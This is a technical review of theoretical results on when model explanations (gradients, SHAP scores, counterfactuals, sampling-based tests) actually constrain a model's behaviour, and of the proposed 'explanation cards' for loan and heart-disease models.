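The gradient is informative in the last three rows, but the last row is the only one where it determines whether the output is higher half a unit away. The definition is this lenient because any restriction on the outputs counts, however small. The group presents informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but stresses that it is far from sufficient.

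The applicant doesn't have to assume a limit if the bank supplies one. The group proves that the gradient is informative for all functions with bounded, continuous gradients if the bank also reports a radius and guarantees a maximum rate at which the gradient changes within it. Suppose the bank reports a gradient of 0.2 points per unit of income and guarantees that it changes by at most 0.01 per unit for incomes within 10 of the applicant's. A raise of 10 then adds 2 points, give or take 0.5.

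### SHAP and the depth of trees

SHAP scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant, so one might expect them to reveal more than the gradient does. For deep trees they don't. Suppose two features vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and the applicant is at (0.5, 0.5). Consider two trees:

- The first outputs 0 for everyone.
- The second outputs 1 if both features are above 0.5 or both are below, and −1 if one is above and the other below. However, it outputs 0 whenever either feature is within 0.005 of 0.5.

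Both trees output 0 for the applicant and give SHAP scores of (0, 0), although their outputs differ for 98% of applicants. The second tree's average output is 0 because its positive and negative regions balance. If either feature is known to be 0.5, its output is always 0. Its value function is therefore zero for every set of known features.

The general proof uses the same gap. Interventional SHAP scores at $x_0$ depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn applicant almost never shares an exact value with $x_0$. The proof starts with the true model, puts a tiny box around each sampled applicant, and changes the outputs in those boxes to any chosen pattern. It then adjusts the output in one more box to restore the average. The new tree has the same prediction and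 the same SHAP scores at $x_0$, so the scores don't rule out the pattern.

The proof works without a limit on outputs, but the theorem as printed restricts them to the range from −1 to 1, and the adjustment in the last box may need values outside that range. The limit creates a small exception when a tree outputs 1 everywhere. Its scores then imply that the average is 1, so every other applicant must get 1 too.

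The result also holds for sums of one-feature trees, even though each SHAP score in such a model is a point on that feature's curve. If the curve can jump anywhere, we can't infer anything about one applicant's point from another's.

The group also proves that the negative results in the table hold for any finite number of explanations of the same model, because the boxes can avoid the feature values of all the explained applicants at once. This is compatible with the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues that SHAP scores can show that a model ignores a feature, because their exact result requires scores throughout the extended support, which for continuous features means infinitely many points. A finite sample might support conclusions that are probably right, but this framework counts only what the user can exclude with certainty. The group leaves the weaker standard to future work.

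Bounding the depth changes the result because a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves and therefore at most $2^K$ different outputs. For example, suppose a tree splits once on its only feature, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If an applicant at 0.3 gets an output of 0 and a SHAP score of −0.2, the average output is 0.2. A second applicant at 0.35 also gets 0 if the split doesn't separate the two. If it does, everyone above 0.35 gets the same output as the second applicant, which must be about 0.3 for the average to be 0.2. Without the SHAP score, that output could be any number.

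For deeper trees, the group draws a sample that has to cover all $2^K$ leaves, so that the sampled outputs determine the average almost completely. A sum of 100 trees of depth 3, a common kind of model, can be rewritten as one tree of depth at most 300. The theorem therefore applies to it, but the proof would need a sample of about $2^{300}$ applicants. A depth limit also doesn't distinguish the two trees in the first example, because both have a depth of at most 4.

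The negative result depends on the features being continuous. If each feature takes only a few values, a large enough sample can contain every possible input, and the model's outputs on that sample determine the average. The group proves that SHAP is informative in an equivalent case, where the model is constant on each cell of a known grid. Even then, SHAP can be uninformative if some inputs never occur. If two features are always equal and the user already knows the model's average output, the scores depend only on the prediction and on outputs for impossible combinations, so they rule out nothing about how the model behaves on real inputs.

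### Two kinds of failure

In the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, the user knows the method and the baseline and has a specific question about the model near the input. The user fails if the scores can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. In the framework of Günther, Szabados and colleagues, the user knows the prediction and the set of possible models but has no particular question, and fails if the explanation doesn't rule out any pattern of outputs for other people. This second group has to prove its results separately for each method, but the results aren't limited to complete and linear methods.

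An explanation can pass one standard and fail the other. Models $A$ and $B$ from the impossibility proof both output 0 at the input and get a score of 2 with a baseline of 3, though one rises near the input and the other falls. Neither is ever steeper than 1.5. Suppose the user knows that the true model is never steeper than 1.5 either. From the prediction and the score, the user can work out that the output at 3 is −2, so the output at 2.9 must lie between −2.15 and −1.85. From the prediction alone, it could have been anywhere from −4.35 to 4.35. The score is informative if some people have values near 3, but the user still can't tell from it whether the output rises or falls near the input.

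An explanation can also answer an applicant's questions and still be uninformative by the group's definition. Suppose the bank gives the applicant a complete graph of how the score changes with income while the credit history stays at exactly 2 years. The graph answers every question about a raise. But if the bank's model could be any continuous function, the graph is uninformative by that definition, because a random applicant almost never has exactly 2 years of credit history.

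The local counterfactual standard suits someone who plans to change one feature and keep the rest fixed. Informativeness is closer to what an auditor needs, or what an applicant needs if several of their circumstances will change before they reapply.

The two frameworks also seem to disagree about the gradient because they make their choices in a different order. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model first, then prove the gradient reliable for changes that are small enough for that model. Günther, Szabados and their colleagues draw the sample first, then construct a model whose output changes direction before the nearest sampled point.

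### Running the model near the input

Anyone who can run the model can answer a local question more directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test for spurious features, which checks whether the model's output stays at or below 0 when $p$ features rise by up to $\delta$, or reaches $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range. The test runs the model at $n$ random points in the range and reports a change if any output is above 0. It assumes that the model is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any feature. A hospital can use the test for its watermark by subtracting the model's current output from each new output and looking for any difference from 0.

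The test never reports a change when the output stays at or below 0, so its true negative rate is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues give its true positive rate as

$$\text{TPR} = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

For one feature with $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is 0.4. The probability that five runs all miss is $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$, so the true positive rate is about 92%.

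The reasoning is that an output of 0.01 can't fall to 0 in a distance of less than 0.01, so it must be positive for 0.01 on either side of its peak. This is 0.02 out of a range of 0.05, or 40%. But the proof fails when the peak is at the edge of the range. The model $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.04)$ is positive only above 0.04 and reaches 0.01 only at 0.05, the edge of the range. Each run then has a 20% chance of finding the change, and five runs find it 67% of the time. To cover the worst case, the formula needs $\varepsilon$ in place of $2\varepsilon$, and it takes 12 runs to reach 92%.

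The user can do better by choosing the points. Every value between 0 and 0.05 lies less than 0.01 from one of 0.008, 0.025 and 0.042. Three runs at those values will therefore always detect a change of 0.01.

Checking several features together takes many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels, with the same values of $L$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, and report that roughly 20,000 runs give a true positive rate above 90%. But random points need about 22 million runs if the output peaks in a corner of the range. A grid with the three chosen values for each pixel needs $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ runs and gives no false negatives.

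No strategy can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any way of choosing the points,

$$\text{TNR} + \text{TPR} \le 1 + \frac{n}{\lfloor L\delta/2\varepsilon \rfloor^{p}}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the two rates to add up to 1.9, ten pixels need at least 922 runs and twenty pixels need more than 940,000. The cost comes from looking for changes that appear only when several pixels move together. If the hospital wants to know whether each of the ten pixels matters by itself, 30 runs and the current output are enough.

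The guarantee depends on knowing $L$. Decision trees have no finite $L$ because their outputs jump, and the output could jump up and back down between any two points the user tests. But someone with access to the tree can read its thresholds directly.

### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proposes that providers of explanations should test how far each explanation holds and report the results in plain language. A bank, for example, can run tests on its model that a loan applicant usually can't. The provider would have to state on the card which conclusions are safe, so readers would no longer have to know this themselves.

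One of their cards accompanies a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would change the decision. In the example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant who has no savings. According to the explanation, saving 100 Deutschmarks would reverse the decision. According to the card, this will work as long as the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might.

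These conditions describe a region of stability, in which the decision stays the same. Günther and colleagues find it by following the path of the suggested input through the tree and collecting the thresholds along the way. They prove that a counterfactual explanation with such a region is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. A guarantee that covers only higher savings, with everything else unchanged, is not informative in that case. This makes sense because an applicant who needs two years to save the money will be two years older by then, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

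The SHAP card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. Suppose a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age, and a plot of many patients' scores shows that the age score rises with age. This does not guarantee that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older, though the doctor may conclude that it would. Günther and colleagues describe a patient whose predicted risk falls when they raise only the patient's age, even though the age scores of the 50 most similar patients rise with age. The plot shows only the score for age, but changing age can also change the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

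To make the card, the provider takes the 50 nearest patients and the box of feature values they span. For each feature, the card plots these patients' scores with a fitted curve. The provider then varies that feature for each patient, runs the model, and shifts each resulting curve to pass through that patient's point. Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of these curves. If the lines are close together, the plot gives a fair idea of how predictions change with the feature, but if they are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use it for that purpose.

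A theorem supports a similar kind of card. Suppose the provider guarantees that throughout a region around the patient, the score of each feature $j$ stays within $\varepsilon_j$ of the patient's own. For trees or continuous functions with outputs between 0 and 1, the SHAP explanation is then informative if the region has positive probability and

$$\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d < \max\big(f(x_0),\, 1 - f(x_0)\big)$$

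By completeness, if the scores can change only a little, the output can change only a little. If a patient has a predicted risk of 0.7 and the tolerances add up to 0.2, everyone in the region has a predicted risk between 0.5 and 0.9. Günther and colleagues proved this under the 2025 definition, which counts an explanation as informative if it makes the remaining models worse at fitting random labels. The result also holds under the new definition, because any explanation that is informative under the 2025 definition is informative under the new one.

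The guarantee gives little information about the scores themselves. The provider could state that predicted risks in the region lie between 0.5 and 0.9 without mentioning SHAP, and the statement would be just as useful. The guarantee also doesn't show whether the risk rises or falls with age. The condition is easy to meet, since tolerances adding up to 0.69 would satisfy it while allowing risks from 0.01 to 1.

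The heart-disease card doesn't establish the theorem's condition either, because the theorem requires stable scores at every point in the region and only the 50 neighbours were checked. For trees of unlimited depth, the group's result on finite numbers of explanations implies that these scores rule out nothing about anyone else. The region isn't very local, since the full card covers men aged 29 to 62. The dotted lines are more useful because they come from changing the feature and running the model, but they describe only the patients whose curves the provider computed. A doctor who wants to know how one patient's prediction depends on age would do better with that patient's own curve, which the provider can compute in the same way.

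Another of their theorems gives a better reason to use the SHAP plot. If, for each of $d$ features, the score's variance among people in the region who share the same value of that feature averages at most $\varepsilon$, then a sum of one-feature curves matches the model in the region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, which corresponds to scores typically varying by 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. When the bound is small, the plotted curves approximately describe how predictions change within the region, although the error for an individual patient can be larger.

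Günther and colleagues suggest that cards might help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for professional users to interpret the output. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The technical standards for compliance are still being prepared, so it is not yet clear whether a card would count towards compliance.

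Each card has to suit a particular method, use and reader, and Günther and colleagues admit that the SHAP card is more technical than the one for loans. A card may show that the region of stability is tiny or the dotted lines are far apart, and then the reader mainly learns not to rely on the explanation. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people who read the cards draw fewer false conclusions, and leave this to future user studies.
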